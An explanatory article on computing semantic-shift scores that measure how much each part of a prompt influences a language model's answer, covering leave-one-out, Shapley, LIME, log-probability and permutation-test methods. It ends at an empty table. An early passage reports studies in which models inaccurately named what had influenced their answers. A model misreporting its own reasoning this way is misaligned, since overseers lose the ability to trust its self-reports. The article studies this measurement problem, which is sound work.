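# Measuring semantic shift between a language model's answers as a causal-importance score

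## What the score is meant to measure and how it is computed

A semantic-shift score estimates how much one part of a prompt mattered to the answer of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, which often includes instructions and documents that the user never sees. To compute the score, an investigator removes or changes one part of the prompt, has the model answer again, and measures how much the meaning of the answer changes. A large change means that the part probably mattered.

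The score is meant to help determine whether a model would have given the same answer if part of its input had been missing. Suppose a user asks a trivia question and adds that they think the answer is Lisbon, and the model answers Lisbon. If it would not have said Lisbon without that suggestion, the user has only got their own opinion back rather than a second opinion. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) defines influence in this counterfactual sense. A piece of information is influential when the model gives the answer it points to and would not give that answer without it, whether or not the answer is correct.

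Models are bad at reporting what influenced their answers, although asking them would be easier than measuring it. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven leading models questions that came with a user's suggestion, and told them to end each answer with a line naming whatever they had relied on. Nine of the eleven named the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, named it more often (71% and 55%), but they also named it in 65% and 23% of the cases where it had made no difference. Four smaller open models did much better after training, but the training labels came from removing the suggestion and seeing what the model then answered, so the removal test still determined which reports counted as correct.

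### Why people work from the text alone

With full access to a model there is a neater method. A model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. An investigator who can read those probabilities can hold the original answer fixed and check how probable that same answer is under the full prompt and under the shortened one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the average log-probability per token:

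S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the original answer, and ℓ is the length of y in tokens. If removing a sentence from the prompt makes S drop sharply, that sentence supported the answer. The model does not generate a new answer, so random sampling does not affect the comparison.

This is not possible for most of the leading commercial models. Outsiders reach them through an application programming interface (API), which takes text in and sends text back. Some APIs used to return log-probabilities as well, but *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes newer closed models as restricting them, and as reporting fewer candidate tokens where they remain. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports a check on closed models in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini supplied usable log-probabilities for the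 first token of an answer, while the other endpoints rejected the request or returned nothing usable. Even those two gave figures only for tokens they had generated, whereas the method above needs figures for a text that the investigator supplies. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (though GPT-5.1 still returned some). Most people therefore have only the answers to work with.

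### The recipe

Nearly every method that works from answers alone follows the same four steps.

1. Choose a component, meaning the part of the input whose importance is in question. It can be a word, a sentence, a retrieved passage or a step in the model's written reasoning.
2. Ablate it: remove it, or put something neutral in its place, and keep the rest of the input fixed.
3. Sample answers to the original input and to the ablated input, preferably several of each.
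4. Turn the difference between the answers into a number.

The semantic shift is the measured change in meaning, and a component's importance score is the number it receives based on that shift. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) states that a greater semantic shift after an ablation suggests that the removed segments were more influential.

The simplest version is leave-one-out, which ablates the components one at a time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write the score of component s as

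ξₛ = S(original input) − S(input without s)

where S is now the similarity between the answer to that input and the original answer. It costs one further call to the model per component. (Costlier schemes such as Shapley values average a component's contribution over many combinations of the others.) Calls cost money, and a long document has thousands of words, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with coarse components such as sentences and split only the interesting ones into phrases or words.

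Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, give a small case that shows the recipe at work. A girl and her mother are assembling a 360-piece puzzle. The girl places four pieces a minute and her mother half as many, and the question is how many hours they need. A last line tells the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 1, the correct figure, in all five samples. Zeng and colleagues then removed three components in turn and took five new answers each time:

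| Component removed | Five new answers | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/5 |
| Requirement to answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 5/5 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0/5 |

When they asked the model which removal would change its answer most, it picked the instruction to give a smaller number. None of its five answers to the full prompt had followed that instruction.

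The score of 1/5 in the first row is oddly low. Most people would call the puzzle's size and the working speeds essential, since there is nothing to calculate without them. But when they were removed, four of the five answers stayed at 1, because the model fell back on a small, generic number of hours that happened to be right. The score correctly records what the answers did, but it is a poor guide to what a person needs to solve the problem.

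The fourth step is also easy with arithmetic, since 60 is different from 1. But most answers are sentences or paragraphs, and two of them are almost never identical. To compare them, the investigator needs a way to account for chance and a measure of meaning.

### Sampling and temperature

A model's answers vary by chance because it usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. If "avoid" has probability 0.6 at some point and "limit" has 0.4, four answers in ten continue with "limit". Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the answer may differ too. The temperature setting controls how strongly the model favours more likely tokens. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, the probabilities in this example become about 0.69 and 0.31, and close to 0, the model picks the most likely token practically every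 time.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully remove chance from Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's API reference. On several recent models, users can't lower the temperature at all. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) report that the setting can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. On Amazon's cloud service, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only 1.0 or no value, according to AWS's model card, *Claude Fable 5.1*. A temperature of 0 may not be the right choice anyway, because it hides how often the model would have answered differently under the settings that users have.

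So it is better to think of a model as having a response distribution for each fixed input, meaning the probability of each possible answer. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) frames the problem this way. One answer before an edit and one after it are single draws from two distributions, and they can differ even if the distributions are the same. The distributions are too large to write out in full, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible answers of fifty tokens. An investigator can instead draw some answers from each distribution and compare the samples.

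### Embeddings and judges

A word-by-word comparison of samples would pick up differences in wording that don't change the meaning. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", two recommendations that mean the same to a patient.

The usual remedy is an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a separate model assigns to a text. That model's training is supposed to give texts of similar meaning similar lists. If one treats each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, the natural measure of likeness is the angle between two arrows, and cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

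cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. Two arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. The two-dimensional arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 37 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.8. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so here it is 0.2.

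Embeddings take little compute and reduce the comparison of any two answers to a single number. Rauba and colleagues list among their assumptions that this number tracks meaning. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead uses BERTScore, which matches two texts token by token, to compare the original answer with the API's answer to each altered prompt. One reason is that the study's benchmarks graded explanations partly by cosine similarity, which would have unfairly favored a method built on the same measure.

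The other common instrument is a judge, a language model instructed to compare or classify answers. An investigator can show it two answers and ask whether they give the same advice. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to decide whether two answers to a question matched, and its decisions agreed strongly with those of two human annotators. Unlike an ordinary cosine similarity, a judge can follow an instruction to ignore style. However, it usually gives a verdict rather than a distance like the one an embedding provides, and it can make mistakes.

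### An invented example: the clinic assistant

Suppose a clinic runs an assistant whose prompt has four components: a line that gives the assistant its role, the patient's name, a poor kidney-function reading, and an instruction to answer in three short bullet points. The patient asks whether they can take ibuprofen. Ibuprofen can further harm kidneys that already work badly, so the assistant advises against it. Without the reading, the assistant has no sign of a kidney problem and answers yes, at the usual dose. Because removing the reading reverses the advice, a useful importance score should rank it first.

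Suppose that two answers to the same prompt have an average cosine similarity of 0.80, because one answer mentions paracetamol as an alternative, another tells the patient to ring the doctor, and the wording varies. An investigator deletes the patient's name from the prompt, generates one new answer, and finds that its similarity to the original answer is also 0.80. Leave-one-out compares this with the original answer's similarity to itself, which is 1, and so gives the name a score of 0.20. But repeat runs of the unchanged prompt would have shown the same average shift, so the score is weak evidence that the name affected the answer. A somewhat larger score from one pair of answers would also be weak evidence, because the similarity varies from pair to pair.

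Even with repeat runs, an edit can change the answers for reasons unrelated to its subject. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone doesn't show that gender affected the answers.

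The second difficulty, which a larger sample does not remove, is that an embedding reflects topic, length and style along with the advice. Removing the kidney reading reverses the advice, but the answer may still be three short bullets about ibuprofen, doses and when to see a doctor. Removing the formatting instruction leaves the advice the same, but the bullets may become several paragraphs that explain what the kidneys do, list other painkillers and describe warning signs. The embedding may well place this long answer further from the original than the reversed one, in which case the formatting instruction is scored as the most important part of the prompt. That is true in a sense, because the instruction did cause a large change in the text, but the patient wanted to know what the advice depended on.

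Researchers compute these scores in four main ways. The first compares new answers with one reference answer. The second compares whole distributions of answers, for instance with a permutation test, which checks how often chance alone gives as large a difference. The third uses a judge to decide whether the answer changed. The fourth, for models that reason in writing, resamples the reasoning from a chosen step and counts the final answers. Researchers disagree about whether the distance tracks the change that matters, what should count as noise, and when a shift shows that a component mattered.

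## Comparing new answers with one reference answer

Comparing each new answer with the model's original answer, the reference, requires only text, so anyone who can use a chatbot can do it. The comparison also gives a graded score, which can distinguish a component that reversed the answer from one that only added a detail.

The best argument for comparing new answers with one reference answer, though, is that it turns each answer into a number. Computer scientists already had methods for working out which inputs mattered to a model whose output is a number, such as the probability that an email is spam. Those methods work on a paragraph only once something converts it into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call such a converter a scalarizer. In their example, a model is given a short biography of Beyoncé and asked where she was born. The answer "She was born and raised in Houston" gets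 a score of 1.0, "She was born in Houston" gets 0.4, and "Not in the context" gets 0.01. The second answer replies to the question just as well as the first, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer.

### Three ways to share out the credit

Call the full set of components N, and let v(A) stand for the similarity between the reference answer and the answer that the model gives when its prompt contains only the components in the set A. In this notation, the leave-one-out score of component i is

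v(N) − v(N without i)

Removing one component at a time and comparing each new answer with the reference answer takes little compute and is easy to explain. But it only tests each component while all the others are still in the prompt, so it can miss two components that carry the same information.

The Shapley value takes the other combinations into account too. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the components to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and noting how much v rises when component i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average rise over all possible orders:

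φᵢ = Σ ( |A|! · (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ) · [ v(A with i) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A that leaves out i, and |A| is the number of components in A. The fraction is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly those in A come before i. The clinic assistant's prompt has four components, so the fraction is 1/4 when A is empty or contains all three other components, and 1/12 for each of the six remaining sets.

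If the same prompt always gives the same v, Shapley scores add up exactly to the difference between v for the full prompt and v for an empty one. Two components that contribute equally to every combination get equal scores, and a component that never changes v gets zero. Leave-one-out has the last two properties, but its scores need not add up to that difference.

The drawback is that the number of possible prompts doubles with each added component, from 16 with four components to 1,024 with ten and more than a million with twenty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore use a local version, which removes a component together with at most two others, each within two places of it.

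LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") fits a simple formula instead. The investigator makes many altered prompts, each with some components missing at random, and records v for each one. A list z describes each altered prompt, with a 1 for every component that stays and a 0 for every component that goes. The investigator then chooses b and w₁ … wₙ to minimise

Σ π(z) · [ b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ − v(z) ]² + λR(w)

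Here π(z) sets how much each altered prompt counts, and λR(w) is an optional penalty on large or numerous weights. The fitted weight wᵢ is the score of component i. This method assumes that the components' effects roughly add up, so it works poorly when one component matters only if another is present. LIME uses thousands of altered prompts by default, which is a lot when each one requires a call to a language model. C-LIME, a variant by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, needs only ten altered prompts per component and removes at most three components from each prompt.

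### Choosing a measure of similarity

All three methods leave open how to measure similarity, and the choices vary a lot. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses cosine similarity between TF-IDF vectors. A TF-IDF vector has one entry for each word. The entry is larger the more often the word occurs in the answer, and smaller if the word is also common in the other texts. Cosine similarity between these vectors measures overlap in vocabulary. "Avoid ibuprofen" and "steer clear of ibuprofen" have only one word in common, so their similarity is fairly low.

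TokenSHAP generates answers to a selection of shortened prompts, which always includes every prompt with exactly one token missing. A token's score is the average similarity for the prompts that contain it minus the average for the prompts that don't, and the scores are then rescaled. Despite its name, TokenSHAP doesn't use the Shapley formula, which gives extra weight to the shortest and longest prompts instead of counting each prompt equally within its group.

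On the smallest budget, which allows only single removals, each token's effect is measured against the average effect of the other tokens, so the scores sum to zero before rescaling. As a result, a prompt in which no token matters gets the same scores as one in which all tokens matter equally.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and checking whether the inserted words got lower scores than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, and 0.019 when they asked a Llama 3 model which words were important. But random scores, which should give no gap on average, gave one of 0.017, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be noise.

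Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, combined a LIME-style fit with Word Mover's Distance, which places every word of both answers in an embedding space and calculates the least total movement needed to turn one collection of words into the other. It places "avoid" close to "shun", which TF-IDF can't do. But it ignores word order, so "take paracetamol, not ibuprofen" and "take ibuprofen, not paracetamol" have a distance of zero. Dehghani and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, which are now old models.

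Monteiro Paes and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, with a framework called MExGen. It offers six scalarizers, five of which need only text:

| Scalarizer | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Sim | Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers |
| BERT | BERTScore, which matches the two answers token by token |
| BART | BARTScore, the average log-probability with which a second model would write the reference answer if it had the new answer as input |
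| SUMM | Nearly the same as BART, with a summarisation model in the second model's place |
| Log NLI | The log-odds, according to a model trained on entailment, that the reference answer implies the new one |
| Log Prob | The average log-probability per token that the original model gives to the reference answer |

The first experiment measured how much the choice of scalarizer changes which parts of the input rank highest. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between BERT and SUMM, it averaged 0.75 when DistilBart summarised news articles and 0.83 when Flan-T5-Large answered questions about short passages. The scalarizers mostly agree, but an investigator who picks a different one can still get a different top sentence. The rankings from Log Prob differed clearly from all the others. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since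 two text-based measures may make the same mistakes.

To test accuracy, Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew perturbation curves. They removed parts of the input in order of their scores, highest first, and measured how quickly the output moved away from the original. If the scores are good, the output should change a lot early on. When DistilBart summarised articles from the XSUM dataset, the area under the curve for the first 20% of tokens was 14.7 for C-LIME, 14.1 for leave-one-out and 10.7 for PartitionSHAP, an existing method. With Flan-UL2, which the researchers could only reach through an API, the areas on the same dataset were 21.3 for C-LIME and 18.4 for leave-one-out. The gap may be wider here because C-LIME draws on many altered prompts, so a single odd answer has less effect. But this is only a guess, since Flan-UL2 is also a different and much larger model.

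A perturbation curve uses one of the scalarizers to measure how far the output has moved, and a scalarizer generally did best on curves that used the same scalarizer. Log Prob, however, did well on all three kinds of curve that the researchers compared, and they recommend it whenever the probabilities are available. Of the measures that use only text, BERTScore came closest to Log Prob.

The researchers also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each participant saw a news article, DistilBart's summary of it, and two colourings of the article that marked how important each part was. They chose the colouring that better explained how the model had written the summary. With C-LIME, 54.5% chose the colouring based on BERTScore and 35.2% chose the one based on log probability. With the local Shapley method, 60.2% chose BERTScore and 34.1% chose log probability.

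This seems to contradict the curves, but the survey measured perception, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues note. Participants couldn't see what the model had relied on, only whether the coloured passages looked like a plausible source for the summary, which may favour a measure based on similar wording. Such preferences also depend on presentation. *CafGa* (Boyle, 2025) let users decide how to divide the text, and participants found the resulting explanations more useful than MExGen's.

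The models behind these results are small and old. DistilBart has 306 million parameters, Flan-T5-Large has 770 million and Flan-UL2 has 20 billion. The same scalarizer may not work best for a current model that writes long, varied answers. The version of the paper published in 2025 also compares MExGen's scores with models' own rankings of what mattered in their context. MExGen's scores were more faithful, even when the ranking came from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model.

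### The reference answer scored against itself

In the clinic example, leave-one-out gave the patient's name a score of 0.20, although fresh answers to the unchanged prompt also have an average similarity of only 0.80 to the reference. The score comes from a shortcut that treats the reference as the answer to the full prompt, which makes v(N) equal to 1, while the answers to the shortened prompts are fresh samples.

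Suppose that removing each component of the clinic prompt gives the average similarities below.

| Component removed | Average similarity to the reference | Score with v(N) = 1 | Score with v(N) = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Role line | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Kidney reading | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Formatting instruction | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

More samples without the name would not remove the bias, since they would only confirm the 0.80.

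Shapley values reduce this bias but don't remove it. If the name never matters, v is the same on average with and without it, except in the one comparison that involves the full prompt. The difference there is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, and with four components that comparison has a weight of 1/4, so the name gets a score of 0.05. C-LIME has the same problem, because it gives the full prompt as much weight as all the prompts with one component missing combined, or all those with two combined. Fitting the formula, including b, to every version of the clinic prompt with up to three components missing gives the name a score of 0.06.

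The bias adds the same amount to every component, so on average it doesn't change the ranking, but it misleads people who rely on the sizes of the scores. Anyone who counts a component as important if it scores above 0.1 will include the name. If the scores are converted to percentages, the name gets 16% of the credit under the shortcut, when it should get none. The bias also grows with the variety of the model's answers, so a chatty assistant will seem to depend more on every part of its prompt than a terse one.

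To fix this, the investigator samples some fresh answers to the full prompt, compares each with the reference, and uses their average similarity as v(N). In the example, v(N) is then 0.80, so the name's score is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. The problematic Shapley comparison also becomes 0.80 − 0.80. This works for any reference answer, because if removing the name leaves the response distribution unchanged, both sets of fresh answers have the same expected similarity to the reference. The fix adds little computation, since the extra calls are only for the full prompt and their number doesn't grow with the number of components. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the correct v(N) is 1, so the shortcut of assuming that value is harmless.

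The corrected table still ranks the formatting instruction above the kidney reading, because an embedding reflects length and layout as well as meaning. The scores also depend on one reference answer, which may be unusual. Suppose the assistant ignores the kidney reading one time in twenty and allows ibuprofen, and the investigator keeps one of those answers as the reference. Removing the reading then makes new answers more like the reference, so the reading gets a negative score. That score is correct in the sense that the reading made that particular answer less likely, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the assistant usually behaves.

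### Why Shapley scores may not add up

Many people choose Shapley values because the scores add up, but this is only guaranteed if the same prompt always gives the same v. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out what happens when it doesn't. Two components, A and B, are enough to show the problem. Their Shapley values are

φ_A = ½ [ v(A) − v(empty) ] + ½ [ v(A and B) − v(B) ]

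φ_B = ½ [ v(B) − v(empty) ] + ½ [ v(A and B) − v(A) ]

In their sum, v(A) and v(B) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave v(A and B) − v(empty). With more components, every combination between the empty and the full prompt cancels in the same way.

But suppose the investigator queries the model again each time v(A) appears in the formula, and gets 0.62 the first time and 0.70 the second. The two terms then leave ½ × 0.62 − ½ × 0.70 = −0.04 instead of cancelling. Naudot and colleagues prove that fresh samples don't guarantee that the scores will add up. Averaging several samples each time makes the leftover smaller but still doesn't guarantee an exact sum.

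If the investigator queries the model once for each combination, caches the result, and reuses it wherever the formula needs it, then v(A) is the same number in both places and cancels exactly. With ten components, caching also reduces the number of model calls from 10,240 to 1,024.

However, storing the number doesn't make it less random. If the single query for A had given 0.70 instead of 0.62, A's score would be 0.04 higher and B's 0.04 lower, but the total would be the same. The exact sum therefore doesn't reveal the noise, and Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model seem less random than it is. An investigator can keep the sum exact and reduce the noise by storing the average of several answers for each combination, though five answers each would bring the number of calls for ten components back up to 5,120.

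Caching can also bring back the self-comparison bias. The uncached version in *llmSHAP* queries the full prompt again, so it compares a fresh answer with the reference. An implementation that saves calls by reusing the reference answer as the full prompt's result compares that answer with itself, which sets v(N) to 1 again.

Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for the likely disease, with each symptom as a component. They used GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2, and v was the cosine similarity between embeddings. They compared each method's scores with those of the uncached Shapley method. As the number of symptoms varied from four to ten, the cached scores stayed close to the uncached ones most consistently, while the leave-one-out scores fluctuated noticeably. But the uncached scores were also computed from random samples, so the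 test shows how well the methods agree with each other without establishing that their scores are correct.

*llmSHAP* is careful about what the mathematics guarantees. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) goes further and objects that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text. That seems too strong, since the theory applies to any fixed value function v. But it only guarantees a fair division of v. If v is the similarity between two embeddings, the method divides that similarity fairly, but this doesn't guarantee that the similarity reflects the advice the patient needed.

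### Measuring the drop in probability instead

An investigator with access to the model's probabilities can keep the reference answer and score component i by the drop in its log-probability:

log p(reference | full prompt) − log p(reference | prompt without i)

This method needs no new answers, so it avoids both the self-comparison bias and the sampling noise. The first term comes from a probability the model computes, rather than being automatically perfect. If the patient's name has no effect on the assistant's probabilities, the two terms are equal and the name's score is exactly zero.

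*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind. The method removes random subsets of the sentences in the context, computes the probability p of the original answer each time, and fits a linear formula like LIME's to log(p / (1 − p)). This quantity suits a linear formula better than p does because it isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. Since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, the fit also includes a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, which reduces the number of queries needed. In one example about Antarctic weather, 32 altered prompts were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98.

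The method can also score a single statement within an answer by holding the preceding text fixed and measuring only that statement's probability. In the clinic example, one could score "you should avoid ibuprofen" and leave out the bullets about paracetamol and ringing the doctor. If the statement has a probability of 0.30 with the kidney reading and 0.01 without it, the drop in log probability is log(0.30 / 0.01), or about 3.4. An embedding of the whole answer can't isolate the advice in this way.

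Two 2026 papers develop the idea further. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* uses the drop in average log-probability to find which earlier steps led an AI agent to a particular action. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, by Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, replaces deletion with an average over all the tokens that could have stood in a prompt token's place, weighted by how probable each one is given the rest of the prompt. This leaves the prompt at its original length.

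Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, tested whether leave-one-out on log-probabilities can find the documents that an answer depends on. They mixed two such documents with others that were about the same question but didn't contain an answer. With three documents in the prompt, the method had an AUC of 0.876, which means that a document with an answer outranked one without in about 88% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking documents by their similarity to the question did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.484. This is good evidence that removing a document is a better test of whether the answer depends on it than checking whether it is on topic. It doesn't show that probabilities work better than comparing answers, because the test measured similarity between questions and documents, not between answers.

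Exact leave-one-out needs one model evaluation per token, which is still a problem for long prompts. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) showed how to estimate all the scores to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of evaluations that grows like √log(1/ε) / ε regardless of prompt length. They also proved that no algorithm in their setting can do fundamentally better. The result assumes that the model responds smoothly as its attention to a token is gradually reduced, and measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this. But the algorithm has to backpropagate through the model, so it needs access to the model itself and not just its probabilities.

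Even the basic method doesn't work on most leading commercial models, whose APIs don't provide the necessary probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a list of the few most likely tokens at each step isn't enough, because removing an important component can make the original words so improbable that they drop off the list.

The score's other weakness is that it depends on one particular wording. If removing the formatting instruction makes the assistant write "ibuprofen isn't safe for you" instead of "you should avoid ibuprofen", the advice is the same but the probability of the original sentence falls. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* criticizes log-likelihood scores because they can make a paraphrase look like a real change. A good embedding would place the two sentences close together, so the text-only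 method has an advantage here.

A drop in probability is also limited evidence of where a claim came from, because a model may cite a passage for a fact it learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out to this case by treating a passage as the source only if it accounts for at least an average share of the total drop. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested how well such scores distinguish answers based on the passages from answers based on training. They replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false fact, and had relied on its training if it gave the true one.

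On the six models Abbas and colleagues tested, leave-one-out over passages separated these cases with an AUC of only 0.541 to 0.667. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without any passages, at the token where the date appears, gave an average AUC of 0.79. So it helps to measure the probability of the words that matter rather than of the whole sentence. But even this signal was too weak to act on, and according to Abbas and colleagues it reflects what the model knew more than what it used.

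Both approaches also depend on which reference answer the investigator happened to get. With probabilities, the investigator can avoid relying on a single answer by sampling many original answers and averaging the drop over them. With enough samples, the average for whole answers approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

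## Comparing whole distributions of answers

An investigator who has only text can also avoid relying on one reference answer by sampling many answers to each prompt and comparing the two sets. Rauba and colleagues recommend this because single answers can differ by chance. Chance agreement can also hide a real change. Suppose the clinic assistant allows ibuprofen in 5% of its answers, and removing a component dangerously raises this to 50%. Single answers to the two prompts would still give the same advice half of the time.

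An investigator with many answers to each prompt can test whether the response distributions differ. The null hypothesis is that they are identical, and the investigator rejects it only if the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. Rauba and colleagues call their version of this test distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA).

### How DBPA works

The investigator samples k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the altered one, embeds them all, and collects two lists of cosine similarities:

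- P0 contains the similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt.
- P1 contains the similarity of every answer to the original prompt with every answer to the altered prompt.

With ten answers to each prompt, P0 has 45 entries and P1 has 100. P0 measures how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. In the clinic example, P0 averages 0.80. P1 also averages 0.80 when the investigator deletes the patient's name, but it averages 0.65 when they delete the kidney reading.

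Rauba and colleagues compare similarities instead of the embeddings themselves because estimating a distribution in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions takes far more than a few dozen answers. Each similarity is a single number, so a histogram is enough to estimate their distribution.

The next step is to measure how much the two histograms differ. DBPA uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with their average, M:

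JSD(P0, P1) = ½ · KL(P0 ‖ M) + ½ · KL(P1 ‖ M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p · log(p/m) over the bins of the histogram, where p is a distribution's share in a bin and m is the average of the two distributions' shares. Suppose there are two bins, split at 0.7, and the upper bin holds 90% of P0 and 50% of P1. Then it holds 70% of M, and with base-2 logarithms the JSD is 0.15. The JSD is 0 when the histograms are the same and 1 when they don't overlap.

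The JSD is symmetric and responds to changes in the shape of the histogram as well as its average, but it doesn't depend on how far apart the bins are. If all the similarities in P0 are above 0.75, a component that lowers the similarities in P1 to around 0.6 and one that lowers them to around 0.3 both get a JSD of 1. This makes the JSD a poor way to rank components that all have large effects.

Finally, a permutation test checks how often chance alone would give a JSD this large:

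1. Pool the 2k answers and shuffle them.
2. Deal them into two groups of k, ignoring which prompt produced each answer.
3. Recompute P0, P1 and the JSD for these groups.
4. Repeat this B times and calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles with a JSD at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

If the component has no effect, the real grouping is one more random grouping, so its JSD will be among the top 5% only about 5% of the time. This is true for any embedding and any measure of difference. A poor choice of either makes the test miss real effects, but it doesn't create extra false alarms. The test reuses the answers, so it needs no further calls to the model.

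The investigator shuffles answers rather than similarities. The first version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), shuffled similarities, but the 2025 version dropped this because similarities that share an answer are correlated. With ten answers to each prompt, one odd answer to the original prompt affects 9 of the 45 entries in P0 and 10 of the 100 in P1. Shuffling similarities would treat these 145 entries as independent evidence, although they come from only twenty answers, and this can make a chance difference look significant.

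### Effect sizes and p-values

The JSD is an effect size, an estimate of how much the answers changed. The p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. An importance score should come from the effect size, and the p-value should only help the investigator decide whether to trust that score.

Ranking components by p-value would be a mistake because the p-value also depends on the number of answers. With enough answers, a component that changes one word in each can get a tiny p-value. A high p-value doesn't show that a component is unimportant either, because even one that reverses the advice may not reach significance with only a few answers.

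The effect size is above zero even for a component that does nothing, because two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical histograms. An investigator can correct for this by subtracting the average JSD of the shuffled groups, which the permutation test has already computed.

### Testing many components

An importance analysis usually tests every component, and the probability of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. If none of the clinic prompt's four components mattered and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With a hundred sentences it would be over 99%.

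Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 5%, each p-value must be below 0.0125 when testing four components and below 0.0005 when testing a hundred sentences. This keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%, even if the tests aren't independent.

A strict threshold also requires enough shuffles and enough answers. The smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(1 + B), so reaching 0.0005 requires at least 1,999 shuffles. Five answers to each prompt are too few, however many shuffles are used, because ten answers can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways, which limits the p-value to about 0.004 at best. Ten answers to each prompt are enough, because they allow 184,756 divisions.

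Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method are less strict corrections than Bonferroni. Holm's gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the components it flags, which is often good enough for a first search through a long prompt.

### The persona experiment

Rauba and colleagues tried DBPA on nine models by asking a health-care question with and without an instruction to act in a particular role. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers much the same, and four other roles to change them: a comedian, a robot from the future, a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and a child. The table gives the JSD for each role. One dagger means p < 0.05, two mean p < 0.01 and three mean p < 0.001.

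| Model | Doctor | Nurse | Medical practitioner | Medical supervisor | Comedian | Robot | Reviewer | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
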